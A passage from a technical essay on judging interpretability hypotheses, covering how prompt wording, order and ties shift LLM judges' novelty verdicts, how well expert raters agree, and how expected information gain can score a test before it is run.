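| Which is novel? | 63 | 76 | 15 |
| Reviewers judged one more novel | 92 | 53 | 9 |

Removing the statement about reviewers from the prompt lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 40.9% and changed 86 of the 154 verdicts. Either prompt would look reasonable in a published method, and a reader would have no reason to expect them to produce different verdicts on more than half the pairs.

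Mentioning reviewers doesn't explain the whole difference, because the third prompt also mentions them and did much worse than the first. Telling the judge that one of the two ideas did not count as novel may help, but the experiment doesn't settle this because the prompts differ in more than one way.

On human papers alone, the same edit lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by about 21, so a test on only those papers would have made GPT-5.4 look like the steadier judge. Another edit removed the warnings against routine combinations from the reference prompt. In pointwise judging of human papers, this raised GPT-5.4's score by 10.0 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 6.7. A prompt tuned for one model therefore needs retesting before it is used with another.

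Sternlicht and colleagues also checked whether the judges were reacting to writing style. They had a model rewrite every idea as a short plan with two fields, purpose and mechanism, and repeated the test. GPT-5.4 scored 90.3% with the statement about reviewers and 22.1% without it, an even larger drop than before. On human papers, its accuracy now fell by 24 points from the reference setting when the prompt only asked which idea was novel. A standard form makes hypotheses easier to compare, but these results are no evidence that it would make the judge's answers more stable.

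### Labelling the generated ideas

All the accuracy figures for generated ideas depend on the assumption that every generated idea is less novel than every paper in the novel group. Nobody had reviewed the generated ideas, so this is a weak label, meaning it comes from a general rule instead of from inspecting each item.

Sternlicht and colleagues defend the rule by pointing to how they built the two groups. The papers were in the top tenth of their areas, and no reviewer had disputed their originality. The ideas came from a single attempt by a model that was already over a year old and had no access to literature, tools or feedback.

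They also asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing which idea was generated. The sample included all 21 pairs that Opus 4.6 had failed to judge correctly in the reference setting, four of its errors on ideas from GPT-5.4, and five pairs it had judged correctly. The professor chose the human paper every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This is good evidence that Opus 4.6's failures were real, although it comes from one person, who may sometimes have recognised machine writing.

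Even if every label were correct, the test set would have a second problem. All the novel ideas came from people and all the others came from a model, so a judge could score 100% by recognising machine-written ideas and ignoring novelty. Opus 4.6 did score 100% when told that reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not. It still scored 96.1% on the rewritten plans, so the style of the abstracts can't fully explain the result, but the content of an idea can also reveal its source. The 88.9 for pointwise judging is therefore weaker evidence of skill at judging novelty than the 80.5 on human papers.

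Recognising machine writing does not help the judge when a model wrote every hypothesis in the pool. The judge has to tell these hypotheses apart, and neither test set measures how accurately it can do that.

The instability doesn't depend on the labels. If two prompts lead to different verdicts on the same pair of ideas, at most one can be right, whichever idea is more novel.

### How ties change the result

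Opus 4.6's accuracy on human papers fell by about 21 points when the prompt no longer mentioned reviewers, because it judged more pairs to be ties. Ties rose from 17 to 55, while correct verdicts fell from 121 to 89 and wrong ones from 16 to 10.

After this edit, the judge's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 57.8% if ties count as failures and from 84.1% to 75.6% if they count as half right, but rose slightly, from 88% to 90%, if they are left out. A report that gives a single accuracy figure without the tie rate can therefore make the same judge look either worse or better.

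An even split among six calls can mean that the judge chose at random, or that it consistently chose whichever idea came first, regardless of content. Recording the votes separately for each order distinguishes the two cases.

In the reference setting, Sonnet 4.5 tied on 35.1% of pairs that included a generated idea, compared with 12.3% of pairs of human papers. With only one call in each order, the rate for pairs with a generated idea rose to 53.9%. Forcing a winner would then rank more than half of those pairs by chance or by position, so it is better to keep the ties and treat the tied hypotheses as equal.

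### Adding papers, reasoning and search

One remedy is to give the judge the relevant literature. Sternlicht and colleagues gave judges five abstracts for each idea, chosen by searches about its main contributions. In pointwise judging of human papers, the abstracts raised GPT-5.4's score by 6.0 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 0.3. The largest gain in any setting was about 16 points, and several judges did not improve.

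To find out why, the researchers read ten cases in which adding the abstracts changed GPT-5.4's verdict from right to wrong. Some involved novel ideas that combined known parts. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 recognised the parts but still judged the combination novel. When the abstracts included a separate paper for each part, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing work.

In other cases, the abstracts had the opposite effect and made an idea seem more novel. One generated idea proposed a shared representation of taste, smell, images and language. Without the abstracts, the judge described the idea as a broad composition of known components. With them, it rated the idea as novel, noting that none of the five papers covered all of it. The judge was instructed to assess novelty relative to the papers provided, which probably encouraged this.

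A judge of interpretability hypotheses could easily make the second mistake. No paper would cover the knitting hypothesis, so a search would return five papers about other things, and the judge could take that as proof of novelty. Five papers may also be too few to include the one that matters. In Liu and Zhai's conference disputes, that paper was typically the eighth-closest. Prompting the judge to also use its own knowledge and consider whether the result would surprise anyone should reduce this error, but the new prompt needs the same testing as any other rewording.

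A stronger search didn't solve the problem either. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any of the six, a web-search tool and no limit on searches. On the set with generated ideas, it reached a macro-F1 of 78, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to low reduced scores by at most 7 points, but raised GPT-5.4's pointwise scores by about 6.

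They also tested two systems built specifically to check novelty: the literature-grounded checker by Shahid and colleagues, and the search loop from The AI Scientist. In every setting, the cheapest simple prompt beat both by between 8 and 29 points. On human papers with Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, the results were:

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, low reasoning effort | 73.9 | $2.43 |
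| AI Scientist search loop | 65.2 | $77.91 |
| Shahid and colleagues' checker | 56.0 | $30.11 |

Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of novelty. Shahid and colleagues' checker counts an idea as novel if it applies known methods in a new domain, while ICLR reviewers often call such a paper incremental. The checker was much better at finding the novel papers than at rejecting the others, as expected from a lenient rule. So the result doesn't show that the checker is bad at the task it was designed for, but the extra searching didn't help for someone who wants verdicts like those of a demanding reviewer.

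None of these experiments used short claims about model internals. An ICLR abstract describes a whole project, while a hypothesis about one attention head may be a single sentence, with less published work to compare it with, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. But wording, order and ties will affect any judge to some degree, so they probably affect judgments of interpretability hypotheses too.

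### Good explanations with the wrong scores

Many judges write a justification before giving a verdict, and a sensible justification makes the verdict easier to trust. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested whether good justifications come with accurate scores. Their benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave numerical ratings for novelty. They kept only papers whose reviewers' ratings differed by no more than one point, then averaged the ratings and converted them to a scale from 1 (everything already exists in earlier work) to 5 (highly innovative).

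A judge model receives the idea and its related papers, about 25 on average, and returns a score and a justification. The models' justifications closely resembled the reviewers', but their scores differed significantly from the reviewers'. This was true even of leading reasoning models.

Schopf and Färber used a language model to merge each paper's reviews into one reference justification, and an automated comparison to measure how well a judge's reasoning matched it. Some of the resemblance could therefore come from phrasing habits that the judge shares with the model that merged the reviews. The reference scores are also flawed, because the conference asked reviewers to rate "novelty and significance" together. A judge that considered only novelty would be right to disagree with some of them.

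Even so, the finding fits the retrieval cases. GPT-5.4 correctly identified the known parts of an idea both with and without the abstracts, but reached opposite verdicts in the two conditions. Separating what is old from what is new is a different task from deciding whether the new part is enough. A judge's list of overlaps with earlier work can save a researcher time, since anyone can check it against the papers, but a persuasive list is no reason to trust the score that accompanies it.

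### A comparison on interpretability hypotheses

Wang and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare Mechanist's hypotheses about model internals with those of AI Scientist and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Each system's hypotheses covered science, language, reasoning and safety. Unless all three systems ran on the same language model, their scores could differ partly because of the underlying models rather than what each system adds, such as Mechanist's literature graph.

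The judge scored each hypothesis for novelty, impact and testability, with the ten most relevant papers supplied. Novelty meant originality and distance from the closest earlier work. Impact meant the importance of the question and the value of the answer, and testability meant that the hypothesis was specific, refutable and feasible to test. Mechanist led on all three. The paper charts the scores but does not give the values in its text, so the size of the lead is hard to assess.

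Wang and colleagues report no human ratings of these hypotheses. Three human experts took part in a different evaluation, in which each system tried to reproduce claims from 16 interpretability papers. The experts and two LLM judges scored how reliably the systems had run the experiments, and all of them put Mechanist first overall. Mechanist led in all nine research topics by the experts' scores, but in five by the LLM scores.

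That agreement supports using LLM judges to assess experiments, where they can inspect the code, data and logs and find, for example, that a system skipped a control. It isn't evidence that they can judge novelty, because the text of a hypothesis doesn't show whether someone has already published the same idea in a blog post.

The number of hypotheses also matters. If each system contributed 40, the 95% interval around the difference between two systems' average scores would extend about 0.44 standard deviations either way, assuming the scores are independent and equally spread. With ten per system, it would extend about 0.88. Hypotheses that one system writes about one topic are likely to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty would probably be larger.

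The format may have helped Mechanist too. Its hypothesis agent breaks each hypothesis into separate claims and outlines a test for each. This deserves a higher testability score, but a judge may also give a well-organised hypothesis more credit for novelty. If the ten supplied papers came from the literature graph that Mechanist searched while writing, it had already avoided the overlaps that the judge would look for.

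Sternlicht and colleagues measured how much the prompt alone can change a comparison between systems. They had the six judges compare 154 pairs of ideas, one from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 as judge preferred the Opus idea in 38.3% of pairs with the reference prompt, and in 66.9% with the prompt stating that reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not. The GPT judges' preference for the stronger system changed by at most 7.1 points across prompts, both here and in a similar comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.1.

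Those averages stayed steady even though the GPT judges changed between 13% and 25% of their verdicts on individual pairs when the prompt changed, because the changes in each direction largely cancelled out. A judge can therefore be steady enough to compare two systems but still be a poor guide to which hypothesis to test next.

The Mechanist comparison shows only that its hypotheses scored higher than those of two rival systems with one judge and one prompt. The evidence would be stronger if Mechanist also led with several prompts and a second judge from another company, and if interpretability researchers rated some of the hypotheses without knowing which system wrote them. The comparison does not test whether Mechanist's highest-scoring hypotheses are better than its lowest-scoring ones, which is what someone with a limited budget for experiments needs to know.

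### A stability check

Before ranking hypotheses with an LLM judge, researchers can measure its stability without labels. They have the judge compare a sample of pairs under different wordings and in both orders, then count how often the verdict changes.

A sample of 100 pairs is enough for a rough estimate. Most of them should come from hypotheses near the expected cut-off, because a reversal there changes what someone will test. Each pair is then judged with three prompts that express the same standard in different words, such as "Which hypothesis goes further beyond published results?" and "Which hypothesis would add more to what the field already knows?" Running each prompt three times per pair in each order takes 1,800 calls. Another 600 calls repeat the first prompt unchanged, to show how often verdicts change by chance.

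Invented results might look like this:

| Comparison on the same 100 pairs | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| First prompt, repeated unchanged | 4 |
| First prompt, order of the hypotheses swapped | 15 |
| First prompt against second prompt | 27 |
| First prompt against third prompt | 22 |

The row for order compares the majority verdict from three calls in one order with the majority verdict from three calls in the other. The other rows compare verdicts from all six calls, and a change from a winner to a tie counts as a change. Full reversals are worth recording separately, because a change to a tie does less harm than a change to the opposite hypothesis.

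In this example, chance explains few of the changes, so repeating the same prompt would hardly help. Rewording the prompt is a bigger problem than order. Combining the votes from all three prompts would at least stop the ranking from depending on one arbitrary wording.

How often the judgment changes between prompts also limits accuracy. If two prompts disagree on a share r of the pairs, at most one of them is right on each of those pairs, so their average accuracy can't exceed 1 − r/2. This limit is 86.5% for 27 changes in 100 pairs and 72% for GPT-5.4's 86 changes in 154 pairs, where the two prompts actually averaged 67%.

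Stability doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a stable judge can be consistently wrong. For example, a program that always chose the longer hypothesis would never change its verdict. It is therefore worth mixing in ten or so pairs with known answers. One pair could set a reworded version of the published L4.H1 result against the untested hypothesis that the head copies any city mentioned earlier. Another could set the city-copying hypothesis against the one about knitting patterns. A judge that prefers the reworded result or the knitting hypothesis isn't ready to rank the pool.

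If the judge passes, the pairs whose verdicts changed still show which hypotheses it can't separate, and a ranking should treat those as tied. When the cut-off falls among tied hypotheses, researchers can start with the experiment that needs fewer resources, or read the few hypotheses and choose.

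## Collecting ratings from researchers

When a language-model judge's ratings change with the wording of the prompt, the obvious alternative is to ask interpretability researchers to rate the hypotheses. They may know about unpublished work, such as experiments that colleagues tried and abandoned. But rating takes hours, few people have the expertise to do it, and experts often disagree.

The ability to pick worthwhile work is often called research taste. It covers decisions that no procedure can get right, such as which question to pursue or which experiment to run first. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree about generated research proposals and whether language models can predict their preferences. *TASTE* and the other large studies of expert ratings concern proposals or ideas from other fields, so their figures apply to hypotheses about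 model internals only by analogy.

Baig and colleagues note that other groups have built benchmarks that measure taste without raters, using citation counts or citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. To build such a test, someone ranks papers of similar age on one topic by velocity and removes the results from their descriptions. A model then picks which of two papers gathered citations faster. This takes little labour, but papers also gather citations because they have famous authors, fashionable topics or methods that others can reuse quickly. A negative result about one attention head could save several groups a month of work and still attract few citations. The test also excludes most failed ideas, because they are not published, and a short description may omit the detail that made a paper succeed.

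### How far apart experts are

Si, Yang and Hashimoto collected expert ratings of research ideas in language processing, some written by people and others by a language model. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports how often two experts agreed on the novelty of 98 of these ideas. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave an idea the same score only 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time.

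*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) randomly split each idea's ratings into two groups, averaged each group and correlated the averages across ideas. The correlation for feasibility was 0.123, so one group's scores barely predicted the other's. Two thirds of the ideas had only two ratings, so the split mostly compared one expert with another.

Researchers still disagree when they choose between two ideas. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 experts compared machine-written research ideas in pairs. On the 3,888 comparisons that at least two experts judged, they agreed about overall quality 56.8% of the time. The experts could declare ties, so this figure isn't directly comparable with agreement on a forced choice.

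Raters disagree over scores partly because some are stricter than others. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of proposals from creative teams, four raters scored every submission, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. A score of 4 was therefore above average for the strictest rater but below average for the most lenient. Comparing two proposals scored by the same rater removes this difference.

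The same four raters also ordered the proposals differently. Reliability, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals, was 0.17 for one rater and 0.44 for the average of four. A standard formula predicts how the reliability R of one rater grows when k raters are averaged:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R at 0.17, the formula gives 0.45 for four raters, close to the measured value, and 0.62 for eight. Reaching 0.80 would take about twenty raters, more than most projects could get for each hypothesis.

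A high percentage of agreement can also be misleading. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual comments in peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the comments written by human reviewers. But two raters who each call 90% of comments correct, without reading any, would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

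κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For those comments, kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 on the same judgments. Agarwal and colleagues used AC1 for duplicate hypotheses, and their annotators called most pairs duplicates, so their agreement might also look much weaker as a kappa. Asking raters to choose between two proposals mostly avoids this problem, because a rater with no opinion picks each side about half the time.

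### Scoring, discussing and revising

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals. They first had the model infer questions that could have motivated 93 human proposals for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They then added some questions of their own and kept 45. The model wrote 80 proposals for each question, and automated graders and an agent, with some human feedback, reduced each set of 80 to three. This filtering removed many of the weakest proposals, which probably made the remaining 135 harder to rank than raw output.

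Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four raters per question. Each rater first worked alone, giving every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and separate scores for the research direction and the approach. They also reported their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. They could rank proposals as equal and were encouraged to do so when unsure.

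The rubric tied the scale to familiar standards, shown in the middle column below. Its instructions were to penalise work that merely repeated a published paper, but not to mark down a proposal for an easily fixed flaw, such as the choice of dataset. The right-hand column is an invented version for interpretability.

| Score | Standard in TASTE | Possible standard for an interpretability hypothesis |
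|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typical idea from a language model | Almost any ablation of this size would have the predicted effect |
| 2 | Good for a language model, weak for a person | Repeats a published result on a similar model, with no reason to expect a difference |
| 3 | Idea from a research fellow | Makes a specific, untested claim about one component |
| 4 | Idea from a fellow on a good day | Makes such a claim, and the result would change how researchers explain a known behaviour |
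| 5 | Idea from an experienced full-time researcher | Separates two serious explanations that existing experiments cannot tell apart |

The invented standards describe the hypothesis instead of its likely author. Raters given standards based on authorship may be tempted to look for machine-sounding prose, which Baig and colleagues had to warn against in their instructions.

After scoring alone, the four raters split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and then each rater revised their own scores and confidence without having to reach a consensus.

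For every five questions, each of the four raters spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes in discussion. The 45 questions therefore took 9 × 4 × 2.5 = 90 person-hours, or 40 minutes of expert time per proposal (ten minutes from each rater). At the same rate, 200 hypotheses would take 133 person-hours. A one-sentence hypothesis takes less time to read than a proposal, but a rater may need to look up what researchers already know about the component.

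### Which steps raised agreement

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each rater's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. These held-out raters had taken no part in the rater's discussion, so two people who merely persuaded each other would not raise the figure. For proposals that answered the same question, and leaving out ties, agreement was:

| Rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
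|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Two changes together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Selecting only strong-confidence judgments added six points, and discussion added the other nine. Across the whole dataset, however, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Discussion may have helped raters recognise which of their opinions other researchers would share, since confidence predicted agreement better afterwards.

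The sample is too small to establish this. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its 95% interval runs from about 56% to 80% even if the comparisons are independent. The nine-point difference between strong-confidence judgments before and after discussion is well within the sampling error. One researcher, whose agreement rose only from 59% to 62%, supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons. All seven researchers who gave strong-confidence preferences after discussion improved on their solo agreement, but most of the others had fewer than ten comparisons each.

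Discussion also did better than simply averaging the two partners' initial scores, which gave 57% agreement. An average can't correct a misreading, whereas a partner can point it out. The recorded discussions contained 129 disagreements, which Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sorted by main cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would happen, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
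| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Clearer text, a supplied list of related papers and a second reading could remove many of the disagreements in the four smaller named categories, which make up 37%. Disagreements that come from different expectations may need an experiment. For example, if two interpretability researchers disagree about whether head L4.H1 copies cities that nobody holds a belief about, further discussion may not settle it, but the ablation can. Averaging their scores would place such a hypothesis in the middle of the ranking, so it makes sense to keep the individual scores and mark the hypothesis as contested.

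### How the 92 pairs reached 77%

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Among pairs that answered the same question, requiring the two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons. Pairing proposals that answered different questions gave many more comparisons, and the same requirement raised agreement on them from 64% to 79%.

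The filters left 166 pairs, but four proposals appeared in 21, 21, 36 and 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs, 74 of which contained proposals from different questions.

Those 74 pairs made it harder to estimate how well another researcher would do, because often nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one held-out score for each proposal and checked which was higher. Suppose the original rater preferred proposal X to proposal Y, the held-out scores for X are 2 and 4, and those for Y are 3 and 2. X scores higher in two of the four possible draws, Y scores higher in one, and one is a tie. Excluding the tie, two of the three draws agree with the original rater.

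This method gave 77% agreement over 85 pairs, and the other seven had no usable preference. The two scores often came from different people, so a strict rater could make a good proposal look worse than a weak one. Baig and colleagues therefore think the method slightly underestimates agreement. They found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, but only about 70% on the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals. They also used the same ratings to check the effect of the filters and to estimate the 77%, so that figure could be a little too high.

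The 77% agreement rate therefore applies when one researcher already sees a clear difference. Researchers agreed 53% of the time on proposals for the same question, before discussion and with no filter. About 72% of all overall scores were 2 or 3, so two-point gaps were uncommon, and the filters removed most close decisions, leaving only 50 of the 135 proposals. This filtering is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs dependable answers, but someone deciding which hypotheses to test can't discard the close cases, because the budget often covers only some of them.

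The remaining 92 answers also depend on few people. Two researchers supplied 65 of them, and one of the two supplied 38. On 16 pairs, most of the held-out scores disagreed with the answer marked as correct, so that answer may be a minority view. Even if all the raters agreed, they could be wrong, because researchers can share a mistaken expectation about what will work.

### Predicting the researchers' choices

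If a model could predict these preferences, it could replace some of the 90 hours. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, giving each the raters' rubric and asking it to predict which proposal the original rater had scored higher. Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was last with 41%.

With 92 pairs, each score has a sampling error of about 10 points either way, and the repeated proposals probably widen it. If the 19 models had guessed independently, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best would have scored about 60% on average. Their actual scores averaged 52%, with about the same standard deviation. The ranking of models is therefore nearly useless, and Fable 5's lead could be luck. Some other evidence favours Fable 5, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it used more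 reasoning, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs without the common proposals. But Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction, so small leads between models mean little here.

The order of the proposals affected the models' answers. For the most sensitive model, swapping the two proposals changed the stated probability by 25 percentage points on average. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models more sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate.

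The other bias was giving too much weight to the question that had prompted the proposals. Under the rubric, raters were to judge a proposal's quality, not how directly it answered the question. Yet the models based 42% of their justifications mainly on the question when both proposals answered the same one, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question improved five leading models by an average of 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs, from about 29% to 47%, which was still no better than chance. In interpretability, a judge shown the request "Explain how this model tracks beliefs" might likewise favour whichever hypothesis repeats the word "belief", so leaving out the request is an easy precaution.

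Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings were almost unrelated to their own preferences but correlated moderately with the researchers' (0.36 to 0.51). A model's novelty ratings may therefore capture originality that researchers reward but that has no effect on the model's overall preferences. This is a reason to ask models to rate each quality separately, though the result needs testing on other data because one model wrote all the proposals, and researchers may value novelty more when most of what they read is unoriginal.

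### Scientists rating ideas from their own papers

A much larger survey found a different result about novelty. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate machine-written hypotheses about the problems in their own recent preprints. Most of the preprints were in biology and medicine, with smaller groups in social science and chemistry.

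For each paper, a language model extracted the scientific puzzle, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers discarded puzzles and background that came too close to revealing those hypotheses. They gave the rest to 26 models and asked for new hypotheses. Each author received five that differed clearly from one another, including at least two from reasoning models and at least two from other models. The authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt it.

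The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 (about 6%) took part. After a comprehension test and checks for careless answers, 25,139 complete sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained. Despite the low response rate, those who took part resembled those who did not in age, productivity, citations and earlier use of AI. Authors know the background to their own papers better than most raters do, but they are also attached to their own explanations.

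Bao and colleagues used a regression to find what made a scientist more willing to adopt one hypothesis than another. An extra point for probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Willingness also rose by about 0.13 points for every 0.1 increase in embedding similarity to the scientist's own hypothesis, after accounting for the other three ratings. Scientists rated hypotheses similar to their own as more probable and more feasible, but less novel.

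Some of this preference may be justified, because an author whose tests supported a hypothesis has good reason to think that a similar one is true. The survey has no test results for the machine-written hypotheses, so it can't tell how much of the preference comes from this knowledge and how much from attachment to a familiar idea. The extra willingness that remains after accounting for rated probability is harder to explain by evidence alone, though a similar idea may also suit the author's equipment and plans.

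In the machine-written pool, hypotheses from the non-reasoning models were more alike than those from the reasoning models, and every model proposed null hypotheses less often than people did. A null hypothesis predicts no effect or no relationship, as in "Zeroing this head won't change accuracy on belief questions." Null hypotheses matter in interpretability because they can rule out a popular explanation, but raters can only select from what the systems wrote. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and o3, which are now old, so current systems may propose a wider range.

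A model can also learn to imitate the raters from ratings on this scale. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on scientists' preferences between hypotheses. The biology version predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel 69% of the time, and a version trained on all fields was right about 63% of the time in each field. They also found that reviewers of conference papers agreed with each other's preferences 61% of the time, but those reviewers were comparing different papers under different conditions. The best untrained judge, which compared the two hypotheses directly, also reached 61%, so the advantage of training on all fields was small. An interpretability group with a few hundred ratings would have far less data to train on.

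### Rating unfamiliar mechanisms

If interpretability researchers rate as these scientists did, they will tend to favor hypotheses about familiar mechanisms. Suppose a researcher who studies induction heads rates two hypotheses. One describes a variant of an induction head and gets 7 for probability and 4 for novelty. The other describes a mechanism that nobody has seen and gets 4 for probability and 7 for novelty. With the survey's coefficients, the researcher would be 0.57 points more willing to pursue the familiar hypothesis. If that hypothesis's embedding were also 0.2 closer to the researcher's own work, the difference would grow to about 0.83 points.

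The low probability may be accurate, since most strange mechanisms that people propose don't exist. But a low chance of success isn't enough reason to reject a test that needs few resources and could produce an important result. Asking raters only whether they would be willing to run the test hides how each of them weighs probability, importance and the resources needed. Asking for the three separately, with the chance of success as a percentage, makes the weighing explicit and lets others redo it.

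Four raters who all study induction heads may agree because they share the same expectations. Adding someone who works on MLPs or learned features would probably lower agreement and show more accurately how uncertain the field is. Baig and colleagues instead recommend that raters stay within their narrower areas of expertise, because people who know a topic well have firmer grounds for their expectations. For an unfamiliar mechanism, a reasonable compromise is to use both specialists in the component and specialists in the behaviour, and to report their scores separately.

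### Expert ratings in interpretability

The closest study to an expert rating of interpretability hypotheses is *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026). They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances, and generated hypotheses about how its behaviour changed during training. Some hypotheses came from single learned features, others from groups of related features, and the rest from a language model's summaries of the games. The features belonged to a separate model that read the game records, so the hypotheses were about the trained model's behaviour rather than its components.

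Three experts, who didn't know how each hypothesis had been produced, gave yes-or-no ratings to 54 of them. One question was whether they would want to explore the hypothesis further and could do so, which is close to a rating of promise. Yan and colleagues then tested whether hypotheses from each source helped language-model judges tell an excerpt from early in training from a later one:

| Source of hypotheses | Experts' "yes" ratings | Hypotheses that helped the judges |
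|---|---|---|
| Summaries by a language model | 90% | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of features | 85% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 |

The experts' favorite source of hypotheses did worst in the test. A second test, with 32 volunteers and 18 hypotheses, had similar results. The best hypothesis raised the volunteers' accuracy by 52 points, and another lowered it by 28. Only one of the hypotheses from summaries raised it.

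Part of the mismatch arose because the excerpts were only 250 tokens long, while many of the summary hypotheses described strategies that unfold over a whole game. An expert could reasonably want to explore such a hypothesis even though it doesn't help anyone classify a short excerpt. The counts for summaries and single features should also be treated with caution, because the examples that the paper lists from these two sources all have p-values above its own threshold of 0.05. Still, the experts' enthusiasm was a poor guide to whether a hypothesis would help people classify excerpts, so raters should know what a score will be used for.

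A suitable pool of hypotheses about components already exists. Wang and colleagues had Mechanist and two competing systems write 40 hypotheses each, all using Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored them. Four researchers working at the pace of the TASTE raters could score all 120 in about 80 person-hours. If they only needed to choose which hypotheses to test, they could rate the 30 nearest the cut-off in 20 person-hours, with the system names and original requests hidden.

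## Estimating what a test would teach before running it

How much researchers learn from a hypothesis also depends on how they test it. An experiment teaches them little if it would probably come out the same way whether or not the hypothesis were true, however highly judges and experts rated the idea. Expected information gain scores a hypothesis and a test together. It is the average reduction in uncertainty that the test should bring, computed before anyone runs it.

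### Entropy and expected gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a hypothesis that has probability p of being true, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no question peaks at 1 bit when the probability of a yes is 0.5, falls to 0.29 bits when it is 0.05, and reaches zero when the answer is certain. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted entropy from Claude Shannon's work on communication and used it to compare experiments. An experiment's expected information gain is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. Lindley intended the measure for experiments that aim to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision.

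Computing the gain that way means working out a new belief for every possible result, but there is a shortcut. Someone who knows neither the truth nor the result could learn them in either order, and the total uncertainty removed would be the same:

H(truth) + H(result | truth) = H(result) + H(truth | result)

Here H(result | truth) is the average uncertainty about the result that remains for someone who knows the truth. Rearranging gives:

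gain = H(truth) − H(truth | result) = H(result) − H(result | truth)

The second form needs only three numbers: the prior probability p, the chance a of a positive result if the hypothesis is true, and the chance b of a positive result if it is false. The overall chance of a positive result is q = pa + (1 − p)b, so:

gain = H(q) − [p H(a) + (1 − p) H(b)]

A test is therefore informative if its result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the truth. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, makes the related point that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome can skip it and use the compute on uncertain ones. The expected information gain also equals the average Bayesian surprise, which measures how far a result shifts beliefs.

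### Three cases

Suppose we test the hypothesis that head L4.H1 copies any city in the prompt by zeroing the head on prompts that mention a city but not anyone's belief about it. The hypothesis is equally likely to be true or false, and zeroing the head has a 90% chance of lowering accuracy if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The overall chance of a drop is then 50%, so the test result has 1 bit of entropy. Because the test is sometimes wrong, 0.47 bits would remain even if we knew whether the hypothesis was true. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.53 bits.

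Suppose a label for a learned feature also has even odds of being correct, and the test checks whether the label fits the texts that activate the feature most strongly. A correct label passes 90% of the time, but a wrong one still passes 70% of the time because many labels fit those texts. The entropy of the result is 0.722 bits. It would average 0.675 bits if we already knew whether the label was correct, so the expected information gain is only about 0.05 bits.

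The last case is the unlikely hypothesis that a single head governs a chat model's refusals. Its prior is 0.05, and the test is as good as the first one. The gain is 0.584 − 0.469, or about 0.12 bits.

| Prior | Positive if true | Positive if false | Belief after a positive | Belief after a negative | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% | 0.05 |
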